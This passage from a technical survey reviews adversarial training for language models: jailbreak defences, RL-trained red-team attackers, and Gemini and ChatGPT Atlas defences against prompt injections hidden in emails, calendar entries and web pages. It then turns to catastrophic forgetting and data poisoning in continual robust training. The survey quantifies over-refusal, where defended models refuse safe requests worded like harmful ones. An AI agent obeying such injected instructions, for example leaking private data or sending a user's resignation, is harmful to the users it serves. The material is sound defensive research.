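Without the harmless requests in step 5, the model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, much as an encoder can resist every attack by giving all images the same embedding. Even with these requests, a model often starts refusing requests that only look harmful. XSTest measures this with 250 safe requests worded like unsafe ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be typical. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B complied with 66.0% of the XSTest requests before any adversarial training.

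### Searching the embeddings and hidden layers

A language model begins by converting each token into an embedding, and an attack can change those numbers gradually. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Sophie Xhonneux and others introduced in 2024, searches there. The attack adds a change δ to the embeddings of a harmful request x to raise

log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ),

where y is a harmful answer. The update then adjusts the model's weights to lower the same quantity. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, but the training still makes the model more robust to many real prompts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the values in the model's hidden layers instead.

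Hu and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests. These are the shares of requests for which each attack succeeded, followed by compliance on XSTest:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
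| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target model's refusals. MixAT combines changes to the text with changes to the embeddings. CAT and LAT worked well against three of the attacks, but they lowered XSTest scores by about 20 points and gave little protection against inpainting.

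### Searching the distribution of prompts

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the training prompts. CAT searches for the worst small change to each prompt, but a fixed list of prompts omits most of the ways people phrase requests. Models trained with earlier methods can resist an elaborate optimised attack yet still answer a harmful request rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

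Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more varied prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it predicts answers from prompts. A diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, including a prompt that would lead to a given answer. Inpainting uses this ability as an attack, and DAT uses it for training:

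1. The program takes a harmful answer for each of 100 kinds of harmful request.
2. A diffusion model called LLaDA writes 1,000 possible prompts for each answer.
3. The program tries the prompts on the model it is going to train and keeps the 16 that the judge scores highest for each kind of request.
4. It runs CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of the test requests after DAT, compared with 88% after CAT. On Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 18% and 93%. On Llama, compliance on XSTest was the same after DAT as after CAT. On Qwen, DAT lowered it from 74.8% to 46.4%, and CAT lowered it to 54.4%.

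Nearly all the improvement on Llama is against inpainting, which also produced DAT's training prompts. On the other attacks in the table, CAT and DAT are within five points of each other. The comparison doesn't include past-tense rewordings or translations, so it doesn't show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

Training on more effective attack prompts made the model more resistant. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts for each kind of request, the model resisted 39% of inpainting attacks, compared with 78% when they used the 16 most effective. Even a single effective prompt worked better than 16 poor ones, raising resistance to 46%. Varied prompts weren't enough on their own, because without the search over embeddings, random changes still succeeded on 88% of requests.

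### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all the attacked examples in a batch, so a rare but serious failure counts no more than an attack the model already resists. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with

t · log( average of exp(L / t) ),

where L is the loss on one example and t controls the emphasis. Each example then has a weight proportional to exp(L / t). If three examples have a loss of 0 and a fourth has a loss of 2, the fourth gets 25% of the weight in an ordinary average, 29% when t is 10 and 71% when t is 1.

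WARDEN recomputes t for every batch. It searches for the weights that make the batch's loss as high as possible, within a limit on how far they may move from equal weights. WARDEN does not change the attack, so developers can add it to existing methods.

Zhang and colleagues added it to CAT and to CAPO, a related method that trains the model to prefer refusals and uses no separate set of harmless requests. Both train on altered embeddings. The tests used plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by a genetic search. These are the average success rates:

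| Model | No defence | CAT | CAT with WARDEN | CAPO | CAPO with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 22.6% | 12.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | 4.5% | not tested | not tested |

WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded. The tests covered only 40 harmful behaviours, so most of the differences for CAT amount to a few cases.

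The number of needless refusals varied widely. With CAPO and WARDEN, Mistral still answered 38 of 40 simple harmless questions, but Zephyr answered only 19, down from 39 with CAPO alone. A version of WARDEN that learns t gradually during training reduced successful attacks on Llama 3 with CAT to zero, but the model then answered 26 of the 40 harmless questions instead of all 40. CAPO's lack of harmless training requests may explain Zephyr's refusals, but CAT includes such requests.

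How t is set matters too. In a test on Mistral with CAPO, a fixed t gave a success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. Letting the weights move too far from equal also made the model less robust, probably because a few examples dominated each batch.

### Training a second model to attack

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write the attacks. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, use a 14-billion-parameter model as the attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the defender. The attacker receives a harmful request and an instruction to rewrite it without changing its intent. It sees no examples of jailbreaks, so it has to discover what works from the reward:

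(1 − r) · (s + c)/2 · I

Here s, c and I all run from 0 to 1, and I is a judge's rating of how well the answer fulfils the original request. Without I, the attacker could earn a high reward by asking a harmless question. Multiplying by I reduces that reward to zero, whereas averaging the two scores would leave it at 0.5. On 100 test answers, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of three of the researchers.

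The defender trains in two stages. The first uses GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had previously gotten the defender to comply, with a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing. The defender refused nearly all the plain requests and complied with nearly all the rewrites, so GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from. Even so, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites after this stage, up from none. The second stage fine-tunes the defender on its best refusal of each rewrite, or on a refusal written by another model if it never refused, along with helpful answers to harmless requests.

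Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender on five attacks that were not in its training. These are StrongREJECT scores, averaged over two sets of 100 harmful requests, where lower is safer:

| Attack | Before training | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| TAP (tree search over rewrites) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
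| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last column shows a model given the same two-stage training, with prompts from PAIR in place of the attacker's rewrites. That model resisted PAIR very well but barely improved against the other attacks. This is good evidence that the variety of attacks in training matters, although the comparison includes only one alternative to CHASE.

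A lower StrongREJECT score doesn't always mean more refusals. On one of the two sets, the model refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after the first round, and the score fell only because its answers became less convincing and specific. Over the three rounds, the attacker's success rate against the defender rose from 51% to 76%, but the results became much less harmful, with its StrongREJECT score falling from 0.47 to 0.22.

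**Needless refusals.** After one round, the defender refused none of 100 harmless requests from the same collection as its harmless training data, but it complied with only 44.4% of the safe requests in XSTest. It answered 24 of 25 questions about public figures and 19 of 25 that asked for definitions, but only 6 of 25 that used figurative language and 2 of 25 set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report XSTest results for the original model, so the size of the drop is unknown. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, complied with 66.0% overall in Hu and colleagues' tests.

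The pattern may have arisen because the defender learned to treat the form of a request, as well as its content, as a sign of harm. Many jailbreaks present a harmful request as fiction or role play, and the attacker discovered the same trick. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the pattern acceptable because the training blocks the most common kind of jailbreak, but it would be a poor compromise for a product that helps people write novels. General ability also declined, with the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, falling from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. These are the effects of one round, and two more rounds may make them worse.

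Training an attacker has its own difficulties. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe that earlier automated attackers were usually either diverse or effective, but rarely both. To address this, they first generate a wide range of goals for the attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also train both models with GRPO, and note that this is hard because several properties of each model have to improve together.

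### Matching activations instead of answers

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are expensive to train on full answers, which may run to thousands of tokens. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train on the model's activations (the values in its hidden layers) just before it begins to reason. Each training pair consists of a clean prompt and an attacked version of it. The loss is

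Σ ‖h(attacked; θ) − h(clean; θ₀)‖²,

where h is a list of activations, θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ the new ones. The sum runs over every layer and about six tokens that the chat software adds after the user's message, which are the same in both prompts. As in FARE, a frozen original supplies the targets, so the method needs no labels.

If the attacked prompt is a jailbreak, the clean one is the plain harmful request, which the original model normally refuses. The new model learns to refuse the jailbreak too. The method can't teach a model to refuse a request that the original would have answered without a jailbreak.

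Shah and colleagues trained five models on about 100 jailbreak pairs each, mostly made with PAIR, plus 100 harmless prompts. For comparison, they trained the same models to reproduce the original model's full answers to the clean prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each finished model. These are its success rates:

| Model | No defence | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
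|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |

The results for prompt injection, with 500 training pairs, were much weaker. On Qwen3 8B, activation training reduced the success rate of a fixed set of injections from 64.8% to 0.7%, but an attacker trained against the new model still succeeded on 59.3% of the test examples within eight tries. On Gemma, that attacker succeeded almost every time.

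To find out where the defence lies, Shah and colleagues replaced a trained model's reasoning with reasoning in which the original model had already decided to comply. Models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on answers complied. In Qwen3 8B, much of the defence amounts to a shift of the activations in one direction. Adding ten times this shift to the original model made it refuse every jailbreak, but also 21% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, it refused 61% of the jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. Subtracting the shift from the trained model cut refusals to 1%, so someone with the model's weights could probably remove the defence.

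Training models to resist jailbreaks lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3 to 8 points. MMLU consists of exam questions, so it is a poor measure of how often a model needlessly refuses borderline requests.

### Retraining loops at AI laboratories

Developers of commercial models repeat this loop with stronger attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5. In its tests, Gemini reads an email or calendar entry containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private information to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the target function call with the right information in it. This criterion is unambiguous, but it doesn't show the attacker how close a failed attempt came. For one of the attacks, Google DeepMind therefore measured how many edits separated Gemini's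 output from the target call.

To build the training data, the developers used three automated attacks to find instructions that worked and a language model to expand these into many thousands of others. They then added a warning to the prompt, which often made Gemini behave correctly. They kept the answers that did what the user had asked and trained Gemini to give them. They also used reinforcement learning.

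They ran the three attacks afresh against the new model. The email function had been in the adversarial training and the calendar function had not:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

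Adversarial training almost eliminated the threat from beam search, which adds strings of random tokens. The other two attacks, which use ordinary sentences, remained a serious threat. Gemini 2.5 was also generally more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Google DeepMind suspects that the extra capability made these two attacks harder to stop, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow hidden ones better.

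Gemini 2.5 looked far more robust against old attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and only 18% on Gemini 2.5. According to the developers, they would have overestimated its robustness if they had stopped there. Putting the warning back into the prompt helped more than the training did, reducing TAP's success on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, a warning against revealing private information can also block a user who wants to share it.

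The browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas faces similar attacks from web pages and emails. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before settling on it. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and released one such version to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before or after this training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

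OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker, also called GPT-Red, that trained alongside a varied group of defenders. The defenders earned reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still worked on GPT-5.6.

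That last figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training data. Google DeepMind's results suggest that a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 could do considerably better, but OpenAI reports no such test. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it ran tests for needless refusals, but it gives no numbers for them.

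## Catastrophic forgetting and how to prevent it

A developer who retrains a model on each new attack also wants it to stay robust against the old ones, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. Catastrophic forgetting can happen within a single GAN training run as well as over a series of updates.

### Why new training erases old

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that drew attention to the problem. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and soon the network got none of them right. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but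 gradually.

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the network stores everything in one set of weights. Suppose a linear unit has weights (0.5, 0.5) and correctly returns 1 for the input (1, 1). It then trains on a new input, (1, 0), for which the correct output is −1. This changes only the first weight, from 0.5 to −1, and the output for the old input becomes −0.5. Weights of (−1, 2) would get both right, but training on the new input alone never changes the second weight. Training that alternates between the two examples reaches (−1, 2).

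The damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. If the new input were (1, −1), training would raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, and the output for (1, 1) would stay at 1. French argued that overlap between a network's internal representations is largely responsible for forgetting. Several early remedies therefore made only a few units respond to each input, but this made networks worse at generalising.

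A network that fails on every old example may still relearn them quickly, which means it has kept much of what it learned. Other networks have lost that knowledge, so researchers measure the time needed to relearn as well as the drop in accuracy.

### How a discriminator forgets

Because a GAN's generator keeps changing, its discriminator in effect faces a sequence of tasks and never gets to practise the earlier ones.

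In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) trained a small GAN on points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generated points bunched together in one place, a case of mode collapse, and the bunch moved around the circle indefinitely. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified the generated points from iteration 3,000 as real, so the generator could return to them.

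They found the same problem with handwritten digits. A good discriminator should score a real image higher than noisy versions of it. To test this, they plotted the score along a line through each of several real images, adding more of one random pattern in one direction and subtracting more of it in the other. At iteration 100,000, the score fell steadily along the whole line for every image as the pattern was added. At iteration 200,000, it rose steadily instead, so adding the pattern now made an image look more real. A convolutional GAN forgot less on photographs of faces but had similar trouble on CIFAR-10.

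A more flexible discriminator doesn't solve this by itself. In the two-parameter GAN that Mescheder and colleagues studied, the discriminator's score is a straight line, so it can't peak at the real data. Thanh-Tung and Tran added a hidden layer, which makes a peak possible. But they proved that the best discriminator against the current fake alone still has a score that slopes in only one direction, so it scores old fakes on the far side of the real data higher than the real data. When they added one old fake to the training data, the score peaked at the real data and the generator settled near it.

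Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) measured the forgetting more directly in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*. They saved sets of 70,000 fake digits at regular intervals while a GAN trained, then trained a single new discriminator on the sets one after another, without revisiting earlier ones. Each time the discriminator moved to the next set, its ability to recognise the previous one dropped steeply.

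### Remedies for GANs

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old fakes into the discriminator's training data. Old fakes are still fake, so their labels never need checking. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier method that fills half of each batch with old fakes, which leaves room for only half as many current ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran also point out that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so stored images may represent the generator's past outputs poorly.

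Momentum, a common setting that adds part of the previous updates to each new one, acts as a short memory. It made the discriminator more stable on the eight clusters.

Gradient penalties such as R1 help the discriminator's score peak at each real image. A discriminator with such peaks can reject fakes wherever the generator moves, so it has little to relearn from one task in the sequence to the next.

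Thanh-Tung and Tran also propose multiplying the loss on real images by a constant, which requires no extra computation. Over ten runs, a constant of 10 raised a GAN's average inception score on CIFAR-10 from 2.05 to 3.38 (higher scores mean clearer and more varied images). Combining this with a gradient penalty gave only 3.04. These scores are poor, since an ordinary GAN of the same family scored 6.97 in Liang and colleagues' experiments. The change may therefore help failing runs more than good ones.

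### How a classifier forgets earlier attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study a developer who learns of new attacks after releasing a model. In what they call continual robust training, the developer first uses ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs, then fine-tunes the model for 10 epochs whenever a new attack appears.

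Their main test uses labelled CIFAR-10 images and four attacks. The first is an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The second, StAdv, is a spatial attack that shifts parts of the image slightly. The third is an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, and the fourth, Recolor, changes the image's colours.

Fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 69.7% to 45.45%. Fine-tuning on the ℓ∞ attack then restored ℓ2 accuracy to 70.5%, but accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks both alter pixel values directly, so training on one helps against the other, while StAdv is a spatial attack and has less in common with either. After the last update, on Recolor, the model classified only 2.49% of test images correctly under all four attacks. Accuracy on clean images was still 90.4%, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the problem.

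The order of attacks can also affect how much a network forgets. In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against PGD and then against the weaker fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its final accuracy under PGD was 17.14%, compared with 42.56% for a network trained on both attacks together. With the order reversed, final accuracy under FGSM was 34.90%, compared with 49.81% for joint training.

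Some of the first drop may be catastrophic overfitting rather than forgetting. Accuracy under the one-step attack reached 60.2%, compared with 49.8% from joint training, while accuracy under PGD collapsed. One-step training can produce this pattern even when the network hasn't trained on an earlier attack. The results also vary by dataset. After training moved from PGD to the one-step attack, accuracy under PGD was 2.56% on handwritten digits but 20.89% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the 21.45% from joint training.

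### Limiting how far attacks move the outputs

Dai and colleagues prove a bound on how much a network's robustness can differ between two attacks:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (r₁ + r₂) + D

L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under the two attacks. For each attack, r is the greatest distance it can move the network's outputs (the scores before conversion into probabilities) from their clean values, averaged over the images. M is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and D accounts for the error from measuring r on a limited sample of images.

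The proof adds up distances. If one attack moves the outputs for an image by at most 0.4 and the other by at most 0.6, the two attacked outputs are at most 1.0 apart. For the usual classification loss, M is √2, so the two losses on that image differ by at most about 1.41.

This suggests penalising r during training. The penalty is

λ · average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖,

where h gives the outputs and x′ ranges over the images the attack can produce. It resembles the second term of TRADES, with a Euclidean distance in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and like that term it contains no label. The program uses a one-step search for the maximum to save time.

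With the penalty in both stages, fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Part of the benefit came from the first stage, which gave the penalised network 48.2% accuracy under StAdv before any training on it, compared with 2.1% for the ordinary network. The penalised network therefore probably needed to change less during fine-tuning. The bound doesn't guarantee that the network will stay robust to the old attack, because an update on the new attack alone directly limits r only for the new attack.

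Finding x′ with random noise takes less computation than using an attack, but noise isn't a safe substitute during updates. Dai and colleagues tested 144 pairs of old and new attacks on Imagenette. Adding the attack-based penalty during fine-tuning usually raised the share of images that the model classified correctly under both attacks, by more than 8 percentage points in the best case. Adding a noise-based penalty lowered that share for many pairs.

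### Replaying earlier attacks

Replaying attacks is easier than replaying data because an attack is a procedure. The developer needs only its code and the original training images to run it again on the current network. The main drawback is that running every known attack on every image makes each update slower than the last.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) introduced a less computationally demanding training scheme, which Dai and colleagues extend to other kinds of attack. The program keeps a running average of the network's error under each attack. For each batch, it picks one attack at random, with probability proportional to that average. If the averages for three attacks are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.65, it picks them about 21%, 32% and 46% of the time. When the network starts to forget how to resist an attack, its error under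 that attack rises, and the program picks that attack more often.

The table compares ways of making the CIFAR-10 network robust to all four attacks. For the methods that use updates, the hours cover the initial training and all three updates. For retraining, they cover one run on all four attacks, up to its best epoch.

| Method | Clean | Surviving all four attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, newest attack only | 90.41% | 2.49% | 16.1 |
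| Updates, newest attack only, with penalty | 90.45% | 19.20% | 27.9 |
| Updates, sampled attacks | 86.64% | 29.44% | 15.7 |
| Updates, sampled attacks, with penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 26.9 |
| Updates, worst attack for each image | 83.64% | 36.02% | 26.8 |
| Retraining, one random attack per batch | 86.32% | 30.76% | 13.2 |
| Retraining, average over all attacks | 87.77% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
| Retraining, worst attack for each image | 84.30% | 37.44% | 61.1 |

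Replay made the largest difference, raising the final accuracy from 2.49% to 29.44% without taking longer. The penalty added another 5.5 points but took about 11 more hours, mostly during the initial training.

Updating on the worst attack for each image did slightly better than sampling with the penalty, in the same total time. But it lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, and the three updates took 4.0, 5.6 and 8.5 hours, because each ran one more attack than the last. Updates with sampling and the penalty stayed at about three hours each. Sampling is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects many new attacks.

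One retraining run with random attacks takes less compute than the whole series of updates, but the developer would have to repeat it for every new attack. Dai and colleagues report that an update is more than three times as fast as retraining. The argument for updates depends on this speed, because retraining gave better results on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette.

### Distillation from the old model

Sometimes a developer can no longer use the earlier data, for example for legal reasons. Only the old model then retains what was learned from that data, so the new model can be trained to match its outputs, which is called distillation. FARE and DeACL also train a model to match the outputs of a frozen encoder.

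The method of Zhou and Hua, anisotropic and isotropic replay (AIR), creates substitutes for the old data from images altered by the new attack:

1. The program trains the new model on the attacked images and their labels, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. It adds random noise to these images and rotates, crops, flips or partly erases them. The new model trains to give the same outputs on the results as the old model does. This is the isotropic part.
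3. It blends pairs of attacked images, giving the first a random weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and again trains the new model to match the old one. This is the anisotropic part.
4. A further loss term pulls together the new model's own outputs for the attacked images and their noisy versions.

The noise partly breaks up the pattern of the new attack, so the old model's outputs are more likely to be sensible. On CIFAR-10, after a model trained against PGD was trained against the one-step attack using AIR, its accuracy under PGD was 43.00%, about the same as with joint training. Its accuracy under the one-step attack was 52.3%, compared with 60.2% without AIR.

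AIR stores no old data, but it must keep a copy of the old model and run it on two extra versions of every batch. Zhou and Hua tested robustness only with the two attacks used in training, so the scores may be too high, as RoCL's were. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) also argue in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* that AIR may fail when successive attacks differ greatly, because altered versions of the new images then contain little information about the old attack.

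### Elastic weight consolidation

Another remedy restricts the weights themselves. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which holds each weight near its old value with a force that depends on how much the old task needed it. The loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ is the weight's importance to that task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. To estimate Fᵢ, the program computes how the log-probability of the correct answer changes with the weight, squares that gradient and averages it over examples from the old task. These averages are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix.

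For example, suppose a weight has an old value of 1, the new task's loss is ½(θ − 3)², and λ is 1. The weight would move to 3 without the penalty, but the penalty makes it settle at (3 + F)/(1 + F), where F is the weight's importance. A weight with an importance of 9 moves only to 1.2, while one with an importance of 0.25 moves to 2.6.

Once EWC has computed each weight's importance, it needs no old data, but it has to store two numbers for every weight. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, computing the importances takes an extra pass over the training data. This can take much less computation in practice, since *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 CIFAR-10 images were enough for a stable estimate. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks and that other researchers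 have questioned the penalty's use for longer sequences of tasks.

GAN training has no clear boundaries between tasks, so Liang and colleagues treat each block of a fixed number of iterations as a task. They combine the penalties from elastic weight consolidation (EWC) into a running total, which keeps storage constant, and gradually discount the older ones. Without the discount, EWC could keep the discriminator close to the poor weights it had at the start of training.

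On data arranged in a ring of eight clusters, EWC raised the inception score from 2.8 to 7.7, close to the real data's 7.9. Treating every weight as equally important gave 7.3, so most of the gain came from limiting changes to the weights rather than from estimating each weight's importance. EWC slowed training from 88 iterations per second to 74, or to 83 when the program updated the importances less often. On CIFAR-10, EWC improved the Fréchet inception distance from 41.4 to 34.8 for an ordinary GAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. This fits Thanh-Tung and Tran's argument that gradient penalties already prevent much of the forgetting.

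EWC is less effective at preventing forgetting when a network is trained against successive attacks. In Zhou and Hua's test, it raised final accuracy under PGD only from 17.14% to 24.44%, and it lowered accuracy under the new attack from 60.2% to 45.2%. French describes "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights destroys much of what a network has learned. EWC's smooth penalty on each separate weight can't represent these cliffs, which may partly explain the poor result.

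### Separate parts for each attack

A network can also avoid overwriting by using different parameters for different attacks. Wang and colleagues start from a frozen CLIP model and add small trainable modules. Each attack has its own router, a single layer that selects which modules to use and how much weight to give each. Because the system isn't given the attack type, another network selects the router for each image. Training that network requires only the average and spread of the features seen under each earlier attack, not the images.

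After seven successive attacks on ImageNet, accuracy was between 60.7% and 64.1% under each attack, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for the best earlier method tested. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 75.9% versus 71.5%. However, all seven methods tested did better under PGD than under the one-step attack. PGD normally does more damage at the same budget, so the tests were probably too weak. An attacker who knows about the routers could also try to make the system choose the wrong one.

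### When adversarial training speeds up forgetting

Adversarial training can make a network forget clean data faster. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 one group of classes at a time, while replaying a small store of images from earlier groups. With 200 stored images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 17.9% but lowered final clean accuracy from 48.8% to 28.2%. Forgetting, the average drop in accuracy on earlier classes, rose from 60.0 to 80.6 points.

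This happens because the loss gradient pushes down the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. Suppose the new class is "ship" and an old one is "cat". On a clean image of a ship, the network might give "cat" a probability of 0.05. An attack might raise this to 0.40, and the update then pushes the score for "cat" down eight times as hard. The batch contains many ships and few cats, so few examples push the score for "cat" back up.

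Storing more images helps. With 5,120 stored images, final accuracy on clean images was 61.9% with adversarial training and 83.3% without it. Mi and colleagues also found that attacking only the stored images reduced the forgetting of clean data, while attacking all the images increased it. Their method adjusts the class scores so that training suppresses old classes less, and it gives priority to storing images that are hard to attack. It improved accuracy on attacked images by up to 8.1 percentage points.

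Robustness and memory can also depend on different parts of a method. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses attacks to reduce forgetting as a model learns six language tasks in turn. One of its modules provided most of the robustness, while another mainly reduced forgetting. A good result on one measure therefore does not guarantee a good result on the other.

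### Attacks on the updates themselves

Updating a network regularly gives an attacker repeated chances to tamper with its training data. In August 2026, Kluss and Bunzel showed in *Catastrophic Learning* that altered data in one round of training can stop a network from learning the data in a later round. They ran 4,480 simulations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using three methods designed to prevent forgetting and adding one new class per round.

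One attack gave the images of an early class the label of a class that hadn't arrived yet. For example, the network learned handwritten 2s as "9", then learned the real 9s badly when they arrived. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 points on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10. Another attack kept the labels but replaced the images with those of the later class. On CIFAR-10, this increased forgetting by up to about 25 points.

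Both attacks alter every image in a round, so a developer could catch them by looking at a few images. Kluss and Bunzel also used PGD to make changes that are hard to see. When they altered the new class's own training images, accuracy on clean test images of that class fell to nearly zero. When they altered only the previous round, the effect on the next class was small and inconsistent, and accuracy sometimes rose. Hidden damage to a future round is possible in principle, but the versions that worked well were easy to notice.

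### A check to run after every update

A developer can find most of these problems by comparing each new model with the previous one:

1. Set aside some test images that never enter training, and keep a list of every known attack with its settings.
2. Before the update, record clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and the share of images that survive all of them.
3. After the update, run every attack again from the start against the new model. Saved attacks on the old model aren't enough, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini 2.5.
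4. Compare the results attack by attack, since an average can hide a collapse under one of them. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of a point or two may be chance.
5. If accuracy under an old attack has fallen, train briefly on that attack and test again. A quick recovery means that adding replay will probably fix the problem. A slow one is a reason to go back to the previous model and repeat the update with replay from the start.
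6. Check that the model has learned the new material too. If it hasn't, inspect the data from this round and earlier ones for tampering before training any longer.

If an encoder has no classifier, the developer can record how far each attack moves the embeddings relative to the usual distance between the embeddings of different images. Without that comparison, an encoder that shrinks all its embeddings would seem to have become more robust.

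A GAN's developer can save a batch of fakes every few thousand iterations and score them with the current discriminator. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's test on digits, a discriminator with a gradient penalty kept giving old fakes a probability below 0.5 of being real, while the ordinary discriminator's scores for the same fakes varied unpredictably. If old fakes start to pass as real, the developer can add some of them to the training data or strengthen the gradient penalty before the generator starts producing similar fakes again.

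## Measuring robustness and its cost in accuracy

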